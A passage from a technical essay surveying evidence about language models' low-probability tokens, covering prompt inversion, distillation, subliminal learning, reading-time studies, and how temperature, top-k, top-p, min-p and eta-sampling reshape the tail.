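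Recording the distribution at several steps of the response raised exact recovery of the chat model's prompts to 51%. In the same comparison, a method that reads only text recovered 21% of the chat model's prompts and 41% of the base model's. The base model figure is well above what a single distribution allowed, partly because base models often repeat their prompts. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) and *PTP* (2026) continue this work with methods that need only the text of the responses.

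These experiments show that tail log-probabilities depend on the prompt in a regular way that another network can learn, but they don't test whether the level or rank of a small probability is accurate. Suppose a model always made one token a thousand times too improbable. Every difference involving that token would shift by the same 6.9 nats, and an inverter would learn the shifted values. Recovery would also be just as good if every change had the wrong sign. A log-ratio of 9.2 nats therefore contains information about how two prompts differ, but it may not indicate how likely the output is.

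### Teaching a smaller model

Distillation tests whether the tail helps predict real text. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to match the probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). Storing the teacher's full distribution for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary, so developers often keep only the top $K$ tokens at each position. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, measured how much this shortcut harms the student by training students with 300 million weights from a teacher with three billion.

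| What the student learned from | Teacher tokens per position | Loss on text | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text alone | none | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| Top tokens only | 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top tokens only | 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Top tokens, with the rest spread evenly | 50 | 2.85 | 0.4% |
| Top tokens, with the rest as one block | 50 | 2.77 | 0.4% |
| Tokens drawn at random from the teacher | about 12 | 2.75 | 0.8% |
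| The teacher's full distribution | all | 2.75 | 0.7% |

Keeping 12 top tokens was worse than having no teacher at all. The reason lies in the loss, which compares the teacher's probability $t_i$ with the student's $p_i$ over the kept tokens only. It is lowest when

$$p_i = \frac{t_i}{\sum_{j \in K} t_j}$$

If the kept tokens have 80% of the teacher's probability, a token at 0.40 in the teacher becomes 0.50 in the student, and every token that wasn't kept goes to zero. This error shows up in the ECE because it changes the most likely token's probability.

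The middle rows of the table separate the tail's total probability from its distribution over tokens. Treating all the other tokens as one block gives the student their total probability but not how it is divided among them. That was enough to remove the calibration error and bring the loss close to the best result. Spreading the same total evenly over the vocabulary also fixed the calibration, but gave a worse loss than training on text alone. The real tail is evidently far from uniform, which counts against the nearly uniform smoothing that Hewitt and colleagues assume.

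The most successful shortcut samples tokens from the teacher in proportion to their probability, so that every token has the right weight on average. With about 12 distinct tokens per position, the resulting update to the student's parameters pointed within 4 degrees of the update from the full distribution. The update from the top 12 tokens was off by 58 degrees and more than twice as long. The method also worked for a student with three billion parameters, which reached a loss of 2.35, compared with 2.34 for full distillation and 2.50 for the top 12 tokens.

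The experiment can show little about very small probabilities because tokens that improbable are rarely sampled. If the software makes 50 draws at each position, a token with a probability of $10^{-6}$ comes up about once in every 20,000 positions where it has that probability. The student matched full distillation even though any given token this improbable was missing from its samples in nearly all contexts. So the results support treating the tail's total probability as informative, with weaker support for the way the teacher divides it among fairly improbable tokens. They provide almost no evidence about whether one token should have $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-9}$. When Anshumann and colleagues trained the small students on ten times as much text, distillation no longer gave a lower loss, although the distilled students kept a small lead on other tests.

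### Tokens that move together

The softmax bottleneck links tokens' logits, so changing one token's probability can also change another's. Some researchers have used this to explain subliminal learning. In the original experiments, a teacher model with a system prompt to love cats wrote sequences of numbers. Software removed everything except the numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on them became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

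*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the linked-token explanation to Zur and colleagues, who call such tokens entangled. On this account, raising the probability of "cat" also raises the probabilities of certain numbers, so the teacher writes those numbers a little more often. Training the student to write them then raises the student's probability of "cat". If this is right, the probability of a tail token can rise reproducibly for reasons unrelated to its meaning, and a log-ratio would show that rise like any other.

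Two findings by Nief and colleagues make it hard to explain the effect by fixed links between tokens alone. The first concerns LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest when these matrices were medium-sized and vanished when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. The second is that the effect depended on the system prompt. With the same prompt in training and testing, a student named wolves in up to 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. With no system prompt in testing, the share never rose above about 13%. The output vectors are the same with or without the system prompt, so any link between them should have been present both times.

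Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced subliminal learning in Pythia-160M by fine-tuning all its weights, and so reject the claim that LoRA is essential. They also found some support for links between particular numbers and particular animals. They counted how often the teacher began a sequence with each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers independently at those frequencies. Students trained on these sequences still acquired 40–92% of the usual preference in three Pythia models, but only 5–36% in four OLMo models, so the frequencies cannot explain the whole effect in OLMo.

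The far tail plays little role in either side's evidence. Nief and colleagues got the strongest transfer for cats when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, so no tail token could enter the data. Tang, Anand and Paulo also trained students directly on the teacher's probabilities, while the students wrote ordinary text that didn't mention the animal. They varied how many of the teacher's top tokens counted towards the loss. Transfer was strongest with between 5 and 30 of the 50,304 tokens, and weaker when all of them were included. Most of the transfer disappeared when they removed 43 animal names from the loss. The biased teacher put words related to its animal among its top ten tokens over a hundred times as often as the original model did, which gave the student an obvious way to learn the preference.

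Subliminal learning is therefore good evidence that changes in token probabilities can be systematic and still mislead someone who interprets them by what the tokens mean. It is weak evidence about probabilities of $10^{-5}$ or lower, and it provides no evidence about their level or rank.

### Reading times

Psychologists can compare small probabilities with reading times, because people take longer to read words they don't expect. In one theory, readers prepare for likely words. Reading time should then fall linearly as a word's probability rises, and a word at 0.001 should take about as long as one at 0.0001, because readers prepare for neither. In another theory, readers constantly revise their interpretation of a sentence. Reading time should then rise in proportion to a word's surprisal, which is its negative log-probability, so the step from 0.001 to 0.0001 should add as much reading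 time as the step from 0.1 to 0.01.

Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, using six English datasets with over 2.2 million data points. They took probabilities from five language models, ranging from n-gram counts to GPT-3, and fitted curves that could take any shape. Reading time mostly rose in a straight line with surprisal. Under the first theory, the curves should have flattened beyond about four nats, a probability of roughly 2%, but they did not. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) also found a straight-line relationship between surprisal and the time readers spend on a word, though it cites other studies in which the curve bends upwards or downwards.

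This is the best evidence that differences among small probabilities correspond to something outside the model. It loosely supports comparing those differences across contexts, because the words come from many contexts and a single line could not fit them all unless their log-probabilities were comparable. It doesn't support the absolute level of the probabilities, because if a model made every word a hundred times too improbable, surprisal would rise by 4.6 nats everywhere and the line would fit equally well with a different intercept. The evidence also stops well short of $10^{-9}$. The main plots leave out the lowest and highest tenth of surprisal values, and people wrote the texts, so a good model would rarely assign such a low probability to a word in them.

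The smallest GPT-2 predicted reading times better than GPT-3, which has over a thousand times as many weights and predicts text much better. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) describes this as a general pattern among current models. With GPT-3's probabilities, reading time also rose faster than surprisal. Shain and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have been trained on the texts used in the experiments, which would have raised the probabilities of the most surprising words in those texts. Whatever the cause, a model can get better at predicting text while its small probabilities move away from human expectations, so reading times cannot show which of two models has the better tail.

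Language model probabilities have one advantage over asking people to guess the next word. In one of the datasets, GPT-2's surprisal predicted reading times at least as well as people's guesses did, possibly because there were too few guesses to measure low probabilities.

### Impossible and merely unlikely events

A direct test of order within the tail is whether a model ranks impossible events below unlikely ones. For *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 openings, such as "baking a cake inside", and gave each a probable ending (an oven), an improbable one (an airfryer), an impossible one (a freezer) and an inconceivable one (a sigh). They compared the endings' average log-probability per token in five models, which ranged from 124 million to 70 billion weights. On average, every model put the four categories in the expected order.

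Word frequency does not explain this, because the inconceivable endings used more common words than the others, which should have raised their probabilities. Counts of word sequences do not explain it either, because the probabilities from an n-gram model with counts from 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not differ reliably between the four categories. The neural models must have generalised from related contexts, as the comparison with Katz and Jelinek-Mercer smoothing would suggest. They even separated impossible events from inconceivable ones, which people consider about equally unlikely. On a scale from 0 to 100, human raters gave the two categories averages of 5.0 and 4.2, a difference that was not statistically significant.

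These are averages over items in which the absurd ending usually has little to do with the opening. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested sentences in which the impossible ending is more closely related to the opening than the possible one. For example, they compared "guest" and "medication" as endings for "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ...". "Guest" is possible but off topic, while "medication" is impossible but on topic. Every base model they tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. They found the same result in Mandarin.

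Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion weights did not perform above chance on these pairs at any point in training, and if anything the larger ones got worse. Training did help on the other comparisons. Michaelov and colleagues cite *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022), which found that models generally give impossible sentences lower probabilities than implausible ones. The two results are compatible because models rank unlikely sentences well when the possible sentence also fits the topic better, but give a higher probability to the impossible sentence when that one fits better.

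The test has only 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin ones, and every impossible sentence gives an object a role that only a living thing could fill. Nobody knows which of the two sentences about the cure is rarer in text, so a model that wrongly gives the "medication" sentence the higher probability may still be ranking the two correctly by frequency. I expect it to be wrong about frequency too, because LeBrun and colleagues' models overestimated the probability of scrambled versions of ordinary sentences.

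A model's hidden states may distinguish possible from impossible events better than its output probabilities do. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) takes pairs of sentences, such as one probable and one impossible, averages the differences between their hidden states, and uses the resulting direction to classify new pairs. If such a direction separates possible from impossible events, the model can represent the distinction even where its output probabilities follow the topic.

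The influence of topic matters more for changes than for ranks, because two prompts often differ in topic. Michaelov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the model BERT was more likely to complete "I wanted to become a" with "pilot" when the word "airplane" came before it than when "table" did. A 9.2-nat rise from prompt A to prompt B could likewise occur only because prompt B mentions something related to the output, even if the output is no more sensible there. The two prompts about computers and airplanes avoid this problem because they differ only in the word "not".

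### Are low logits noise?

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, see much less value in the tail. They plotted the logits that an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 produced while answering a mathematics question. Most of the logits formed a bell curve, and a few were far above it, the highest about ten standard deviations above the mean. They call the bell curve the noisy region and propose discarding it before sampling. They suggest that the noise may come from errors in the training text, training methods that spread probability around, and the inability of softmax to return zero.

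If the logits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.9 nats, a value that *Top-nσ* treats as typical, a token two standard deviations above the mean is about 2,000 times as probable as one two standard deviations below it. Tang, Liu and colleagues therefore argue that Hewitt and colleagues were right that there is a smoothing component but wrong that it is uniform. The distillation results support them on that point.

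Logits can form a bell curve without being random, however, because each one is a sum of thousands of products, and such sums often have this shape. Nazir and colleagues recovered prompts from random sets of tokens, most of which must have come from this region, and they could not have done so if the values had been just noise. The tokens may still be useless as continuations, which is what matters for sampling, but there are exceptions. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that the least probable 1% of tokens in its analysis often included words such as "Wait" and "But", which mark a change of direction in a model's reasoning. These words are probably far more likely than one in a million, though, so they are weak evidence about the bulk of the bell curve.

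The noise account also gives a rough test of the two-prompt example. Suppose the top token has a probability of one half after both prompts and lies ten standard deviations, or 19 nats, above the mean logit. A token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ is then about one nat below the mean, in the middle of the bell curve. At $10^{-5}$ it is about 8.2 nats, or 4.3 standard deviations, above the mean. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, chance alone would put roughly one token that high. If someone chose the token before looking at its probabilities, noise is a very unlikely explanation for the rise, but if they searched the whole vocabulary for the token that rose most, they should expect noise alone to produce a rise of about this size.

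## How temperature, top-k and top-p change the tail, and why they are used

Few systems sample directly from the raw probabilities. At every step, the software adjusts the distribution between the softmax and the random draw, using settings that a developer or user chose. These settings don't change the model's weights.

### Temperature

Temperature divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

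$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}} = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

The right-hand form uses only the raw probabilities, raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose a vocabulary has five tokens, A to E, with raw probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2, so the values become 0.36, 0.0625, 0.01, 0.0016 and 0.0001. They add up to 0.4342, and dividing by this total gives E a sampling probability of about 0.0002. At a temperature of 2, the power is 1/2, and the same steps raise E's probability from 0.01 to about 0.053.

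Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes E about 43 times less likely, but E can still occur. No positive temperature gives any token a probability of exactly zero. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and software usually treats a setting of zero as an instruction to take the top token every time. This is greedy decoding, and only at this limit does temperature remove the other tokens completely. (Rounding can do the same a little earlier. At a temperature of 0.1, a gap of 20 nats between two logits becomes 200, well past the 103 or so at which a 32-bit softmax returns zero.)

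In a real vocabulary, temperature can greatly change the tail's total probability because the tail has so many tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.99 and 50,000 others share the remaining 1% equally. A temperature of 0.7 cuts the others' total to about 0.0014%, and a temperature of 1.5 raises it to 63%. Real tails are uneven, so the figures will differ, but this effect is why text sampled at high temperatures so often turns into gibberish.

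### Top-k, top-p and min-p

Truncation deletes tokens outright. Hewitt and colleagues write every method of this kind in the same form:

$$q(v) = \begin{cases} p(v)/Z & \text{if } v \in \mathcal{A} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad Z = \sum_{u \in \mathcal{A}} p(u)$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the allowed set and $Z$ is the kept mass. Tokens outside the allowed set get a probability of exactly zero, and the probabilities of the rest are multiplied by $1/Z$, which preserves their relative odds. The methods differ only in how they choose the allowed set.

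Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. With $k = 2$, it keeps A and B, whose probabilities sum to 0.85. Dividing each by 0.85 gives new probabilities of 0.706 and 0.294.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling. It sorts the tokens in the same way, then keeps the smallest set whose total probability is at least $p$. With $p = 0.9$, the running total goes from 0.60 to 0.85 to 0.95, so the method stops after three tokens and divides their probabilities by 0.95.

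Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p sampling, which compares each token with the most likely one. It finds the top probability, multiplies it by a chosen fraction $m$, and keeps every token that reaches the result:

$$\mathcal{A} = \{v : p(v) \ge m \cdot p_{\max}\}$$

They recommend a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. With $m = 0.05$, the threshold in the example is $0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.03$, which removes only E.

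| Setting | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.144 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.410 | 0.264 | 0.167 | 0.106 | 0.053 |
| Top-k, $k = 2$ | 0.706 | 0.294 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, $p = 0.9$ | 0.632 | 0.263 | 0.105 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, $m = 0.05$ | 0.606 | 0.253 | 0.101 | 0.040 | 0 |

The methods differ much more in how they treat very small probabilities. Top-p keeps a token only if that token and all the less likely ones have a combined probability of more than $1-p$. With $p = 0.9$, a token at $10^{-5}$ survives only if more than 10,000 tokens, including itself, are at or below its probability. This can happen. Hewitt and colleagues report that top-p allows over ten thousand continuations from GPT-2 after the single word "The". A token at $10^{-9}$ would need more than 100 million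 such tokens, which no vocabulary has, so top-p 0.9 always removes it. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 keeps a token at $10^{-5}$ only if the top token is at 0.0002 or less.

Top-k has no such floor. If the top token has a probability of 0.9999 and $k$ is 50, the other 49 tokens in the allowed set share at most 0.0001, so the least likely has a probability of at most about $2 \times 10^{-6}$. Holtzman and colleagues note that a small $k$ makes the text bland in contexts where hundreds of words would be reasonable, but a large $k$ admits unsuitable tokens in contexts where only one or two words would be reasonable. Rescaling then raises the probability of those unsuitable tokens.

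### Fixed and entropy-dependent thresholds

Top-p can delete reasonable tokens when the model is confident. For a document that starts with "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96. Because this already exceeds 0.95, top-p with $p = 0.95$ deletes every other continuation, so the document can never be about another Donald. After "My name", "is" also has a probability of 0.96, so top-p deletes reasonable alternatives such as "was". Top-p with $p = 0.95$ can delete a token with a probability of almost 5%, which is very high for one token in a vocabulary of 50,000.

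Hewitt and colleagues propose two alternatives. Epsilon-sampling keeps every token above a fixed threshold:

$$\mathcal{A} = \{v : p(v) > \epsilon\}$$

They tried thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.001. None of these would delete anything from the five-token example, and a threshold of 0.0003 lets several words follow "My name". After "The", however, thousands of reasonable words each have a very small probability, and epsilon-sampling deletes most of them. Eta-sampling lowers the threshold in such contexts:

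$$\eta = \min\left(\epsilon,\ \sqrt{\epsilon}\; e^{-h}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the entropy of the distribution in nats, and $e^{-h}$ is the probability each token would have if the same entropy came from equally likely tokens. With $\epsilon = 0.0009$, the second term sets the threshold once the entropy passes 3.5 nats, equivalent to about 33 equally likely tokens. At 6 nats, equivalent to about 400, the threshold falls to 0.00007. The design follows from their mixture model, which assumes that high-entropy contexts receive less smoothing. Later work makes that assumption doubtful. The guarantee Finlayson and colleagues proved for cut-offs is also too weak to justify thresholds this low.

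The practical evidence for eta-sampling comes from tests with GPT-2. In one, Hewitt and colleagues took the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens five more times, to see whether the model would stop repeating them. GPT-2 Large kept repeating in 47% of the continuations with top-p, 26% with eta-sampling and 23% with epsilon-sampling. In another test, human raters compared the ends of long documents and preferred eta-sampling to top-p by 159 judgments to 118, with 17 ties.

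Deleting the alternatives can also help. When the prompt listed countries and their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct next capital, while the two threshold methods also allowed continuations that broke the pattern. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that top-p may therefore be better for answering questions.

### The order of operations

Developers often combine temperature with truncation, and the result depends on which comes first. In the five-token example, top-p 0.9 applied to the raw probabilities keeps A, B and C. If a temperature of 0.5 is applied first, A and B together have 97% of the probability, so top-p removes C as well. If a temperature of 2 is applied first, A, B and C together have only 84%, so top-p also keeps D. D then has an 11% chance of being sampled, instead of the zero chance it would have if truncation came first.

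Top-k keeps the same tokens in either order because temperature never changes the ranking. Min-p does depend on the order. Temperature turns the ratio between a token's probability and the top token's into that ratio raised to the power $1/T$, so applying min-p afterwards is equivalent to using a different fraction on the raw probabilities:

$$\left(\frac{p(v)}{p_{\max}}\right)^{1/T} \ge m \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{p(v)}{p_{\max}} \ge m^{T}$$

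With $m = 0.05$ and $T = 2$, the effective fraction is 0.0025, and all five tokens survive.

Nguyen and colleagues apply temperature first, and one of their main examples depends on this choice. The prompt describes a rainbow as the result of the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. "Light" has a raw probability of 98.3%, and six tokens together have 99.9%. At a temperature of 3, those six tokens have only 54%, and the rest of the vocabulary rises from about 0.1% to 46%. Top-p then removes only about a tenth of the total probability and leaves "light" at 38%, while min-p leaves "light" at 81% and "sunlight" at 19%. The example shows that min-p handles a high temperature much better than top-p when temperature comes first. But if top-p 0.9 had come first, only "light" would have remained, and the temperature would have had no effect.

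Combining two truncation methods raises a similar problem. Suppose top-k keeps A and B in the five-token example, and top-p follows with $p = 0.7$. If top-p uses the raw probabilities, it keeps both tokens, because A alone doesn't reach 0.7. If the software rescales after top-k, A's probability rises to 0.706 and top-p removes B. Two systems with identical settings can therefore allow different sets of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues warn about this double rescaling.

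Some newer methods use logits to choose which tokens to keep, so the choice doesn't depend on temperature. Top-nσ, which is based on the claim that low logits are noise, keeps tokens whose logits are within a chosen number of standard deviations of the top logit. Temperature divides the gaps between logits and their standard deviation by the same constant, so it doesn't change which tokens are kept. In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues object that the standard deviation depends on the whole vocabulary, including noise in the tail, and propose another logit-based rule. They also describe top-k, top-p and min-p as extremely sensitive to temperature. For top-k, this can only be true of how probability is divided among the kept tokens, because temperature doesn't change which tokens top-k keeps.

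### Why developers cut the tail

Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019 that open-ended writing turns out badly when a model avoids improbable tokens by generating only the most probable text. They gave GPT-2 Large a news story about unicorns in the Andes and used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once and looks for the most probable one. The result repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. They found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, so a loop reinforces itself.

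Sampling from the raw probabilities produced the opposite fault. The text moved on from the unicorns to "Bolivian Cavalleros" and soon made no sense. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that each have low probability but together are sampled too often. They estimated that the useful part of the distribution usually contains one to a thousand tokens, depending on the context.

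Even a small share of bad tokens matters because the model draws so many tokens. Suppose that at each step, 1% of the probability belongs to tokens that make no sense there. The chance that a 100-token text contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

A text of 1,000 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one token from the tail. Cutting the tail's share of the probability to 0.1% would lower the chance of at least one tail token in 100 tokens to about 10%.

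A sampler normally leaves a bad token in place, whereas a person can delete a wrong word. The model then predicts the next token from a context that includes the mistake. Such contexts are rarer in the training text, so the next prediction is likely to be worse and another bad token becomes more likely. Hewitt and colleagues' 5-gram model was an extreme case of this.

Holtzman and colleagues measured the effect in GPT-2 Large by generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens and computing the model's perplexity on the text from each method. Text from raw sampling had a higher perplexity than human text, which means that the model gave the sampled tokens lower probabilities on average. Adjusting $p$ in top-p brought the two perplexities closest together. Hewitt and colleagues later compared methods by MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text. For GPT-2 Medium, raw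 sampling scored 0.37 and top-p 0.92. For GPT-2 XL, the largest version, the scores were 0.88 and 0.94.

The evidence that models trained only on text get the tail's total probability roughly right comes from predictions on human text. A sampler soon has to predict from the model's own text, where tail tokens could still come up too often. And if the tail is too flat, as LeBrun and colleagues' experiments suggest, a sampler would produce nonsense even in an ordinary context, without drawing from the tail more often than people do.

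### Entropy calibration

If errors build up as a text grows, the model's predictions should become more uncertain as it writes. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested this by comparing two averages:

$$H = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat{p}}\,[-\log \hat{p}(y)] \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\,[-\log \hat{p}(y)]$$

The entropy $H$ is the average surprisal of text that the model generates, and the log loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the average surprisal of text that people write, both computed from the model's probabilities $\hat{p}$. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal. Too much entropy tends to produce incoherent text, and too little produces repetition.

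They tested 19 base models with between 410 million and 72 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories and 5,000 solutions to programming problems. It was given 128 tokens of human text and wrote up to 1,024 more. As the text got longer, the log loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly. The entropy of the models' own continuations rose above that loss, and the gap kept widening.

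In samples from Qwen2.5-14B, excerpts with an entropy below 1 nat per token included a long list of invented tropical storms and what appeared to be memorised text. At about 2.5 nats, the writing was mostly coherent. At 5 nats, the sentences no longer made sense, and one excerpt at 7.6 nats was a jumble of symbols and fragments of web code.

Larger models were only slightly better. Cao, Valiant and Liang fitted the gap as a power of model size and found an exponent of about −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code, so a model ten times larger has a gap about 11% smaller for prose and 50% smaller for code. The gap shrank faster with size in the newer Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, whose exponents of about −0.13 for prose would make it about 25% smaller in a model ten times larger. The researchers suspect that changes in training data explain this but could not check, because the developers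 have not published the details.

They explain the growth with a simplified model in which every rare token makes all later steps more random. If each token has a small chance $q$ of being rare and then adds a constant $C$ to the entropy of every later step, the expected extra entropy over a text of $L$ tokens is about

$$qC\,\frac{L(L-1)}{2}$$

Doubling the length therefore roughly quadruples the total. Here $q$ is the share of the training data made up of items seen exactly once. The theory predicts exponents from how $q$ changes with more data. The predictions are −0.33 for code, −0.10 for stories and +0.09 for Wikipedia, fairly close to the measured values. Cao, Valiant and Liang acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

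Cao, Valiant and Liang lowered the temperature in steps from 1 to 0.8 and found that the temperature at which entropy matched log loss was similar across model sizes. This is a good reason why developers still adjust the distributions of large models about as much as those of small ones.

Each reduction in temperature also raised the log loss on human text, so the model covered less of what people write. Log loss can't measure this loss of coverage under truncation, because it becomes infinite if the human text contains even one deleted token. A rough estimate is still possible. If top-p deletes 5% of the probability at an average step and the model is calibrated, 5% of the tokens people choose fall outside the allowed set. If each token has the same independent chance of being excluded, the sampler could reproduce only about 0.6% of 100-token human passages exactly.

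Instruction tuning also lowers entropy but makes models fit human text less well, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. Deleting the tail of such a model reduces entropy that training may already have reduced too far. The Llama 3 models were an exception, because instruction tuning seemed to increase their calibration error. Cao, Valiant and Liang suspect that this was due to a fault in how the software split text into tokens.

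They also prove that the trade-off is avoidable in principle. Truncation and ordinary temperature depend only on a token's current probability, but much of the damage comes from what follows the token. Suppose the first token can be F (0.6) or G (0.4). After F, ten continuations are equally likely, and after G only one is possible. An ordinary temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of F to 0.69. Squaring the probabilities of the eleven complete outputs and rescaling them favors G instead. Its single output gets 0.82, and the ten outputs that begin with F total 0.18.

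Applying temperature to complete outputs in this way can calibrate a model's entropy without raising its log loss, but it requires summing over every possible text. Cao, Valiant and Liang approximate it by lowering a token's probability according to the expected entropy of everything after it. A rare word that leads to nonsense then becomes less likely, while an equally rare one that leads to a coherent sentence may not. The method needs a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every step, so it can't be used in practice, though approximations that need less computation may be possible.

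### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves the quality and diversity of text, particularly at high temperatures. Most of their tests used Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion weights, at temperatures between 0.7 and 3. They compared min-p at 0.05 and 0.1 with top-p at 0.9 and several other methods on science questions, school mathematics and creative writing. They also reported that human raters preferred min-p. At temperatures of 0.5 and below, the difference from top-p was within the margin of error. Popular software for running models now includes min-p. Unsloth, which distributes a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, recommends setting min-p to 0.05 to counteract very rare tokens.

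Schaeffer (2026), who had published a critique of the min-p paper with colleagues in 2025, describes several faults in its evidence. Nguyen and colleagues left out a third of their human evaluation data, the ratings for text sampled without truncation. They wrote that min-p consistently scored higher than top-p in all settings, but their test pooled the settings, so it could show only an average advantage. In the first version of the paper, they also gave figures for how widely programmers had adopted min-p, but they later withdrew them.

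When the critics reanalysed the human ratings, they found no advantage for min-p in quality, diversity or the balance between them. They also reran the benchmarks with many settings for each method, and min-p did not beat the others once every method had the same amount of tuning. Equal tuning matters because trying more settings gives a method more chances to get a high score by luck. The critics did find weak signs of a benefit at high temperatures, where all the methods perform worse than at ordinary ones.

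The critique does not change the fact that min-p deletes far more of the tail than top-p after a high temperature. But the evidence does not support the claim that this produces better text than a well-chosen top-p setting at an ordinary temperature. Hewitt and colleagues' MAUVE scores are consistent with this conclusion. They differed greatly between raw sampling and truncation, but by only about 0.01 or less between top-p and eta-sampling. How much of the distribution a developer deletes probably matters more than the rule used to choose what to delete.

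Researchers continue to propose new truncation rules, with min-p as the baseline. *Top-H Decoding* limits the entropy of the truncated distribution and reports improvements over min-p of up to 25.63% on creative writing. That figure is from the most favourable comparison, and the min-p dispute is a good reason to ask how much tuning each method received.

### Reasoning tasks

Min-p and eta-sampling allow more tokens when the model is uncertain, on the theory that uncertainty means many continuations are acceptable. Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, argue that in mathematics and similar tasks, uncertainty more often means that the model can't reliably pick a correct next token.

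Researchers ran models through correct solutions and recorded how often the solution's next token was the model's first choice, second choice and so on. They grouped the steps by the probability of the top token. For a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, when the top token had a probability above 0.8, it was correct 90.7% of the time and the second choice was correct 3.9% of the time. When the top token had a low probability, each individual choice was usually wrong.

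By itself, the result for uncertain steps only weakly supports their argument. If a calibrated model gives its top token a probability of 0.2, that token should be wrong 80% of the time. The measurement also counts a token as wrong whenever it differs from the one solution in the dataset, even if it would have started an equally good sentence.

A second experiment is more persuasive because it changed how the models sampled. Li, Su and colleagues had a model take the top token at every step except those in one range of confidence, where it sampled from the full distribution. They then took a majority vote over answers from many attempts. Sampling only at the least confident steps did not improve the vote and added little variety. The largest gains came from sampling where the top token had a probability between 0.3 and 0.6.

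They propose three rules based on these results. Greedy-Threshold takes the top token whenever its probability is below 0.3 and otherwise leaves the whole distribution in place. Calibrated-TopK keeps only the ranks at which tokens were correct at least 5% of the time for that level of confidence. Calibrated-ε estimates correctness $\hat{c}$ from probability with a straight line on logarithmic axes,

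$$\log_{10} \hat{c} = A + B \log_{10} p$$

and keeps tokens whose estimated correctness is at least 5%. For a model whose probabilities matched these frequencies, $A$ would be 0 and $B$ would be 1, and the rule would reduce to epsilon-sampling with a threshold of 0.05. That is more than 50 times the thresholds that Hewitt and colleagues used for open-ended text.

On a set of school mathematics problems, with a majority vote over 32 attempts, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights had these scores:

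| Sampling rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No truncation | 38.6% |
| Greedy-Threshold | 40.6% |
| Top-k | 41.9% |
| Top-p | 43.6% |
| Min-p | 46.6% |
| Epsilon-sampling at 0.05 | 46.7% |
| Calibrated-TopK | 47.1% |
| Calibrated-ε | 47.1% |

The calibrated rules perform only slightly better than a plain threshold of 0.05, so most of the benefit appears to come from strict truncation. The benefit is also smaller in better models. A model with three billion weights had an accuracy of 81.1% without truncation, 80.8% with top-p and 81.2% with min-p.

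Li, Su and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that writes long chains of reasoning, on problems from the AIME, a high school math competition. Greedy-Threshold raised the share of individual attempts that were correct from 48.7% to 55.2% on the 2024 problems and from 56.1% to 59.9% on the 2025 problems. Majority-vote results over 32 attempts hardly changed. We can infer little from this improvement about tokens at $10^{-5}$ or below, because Greedy-Threshold leaves the far tail available whenever the model is fairly confident, which is most of the time. When it does act, it also deletes tokens with probabilities of 10% or 20%, which are sampled far more often.

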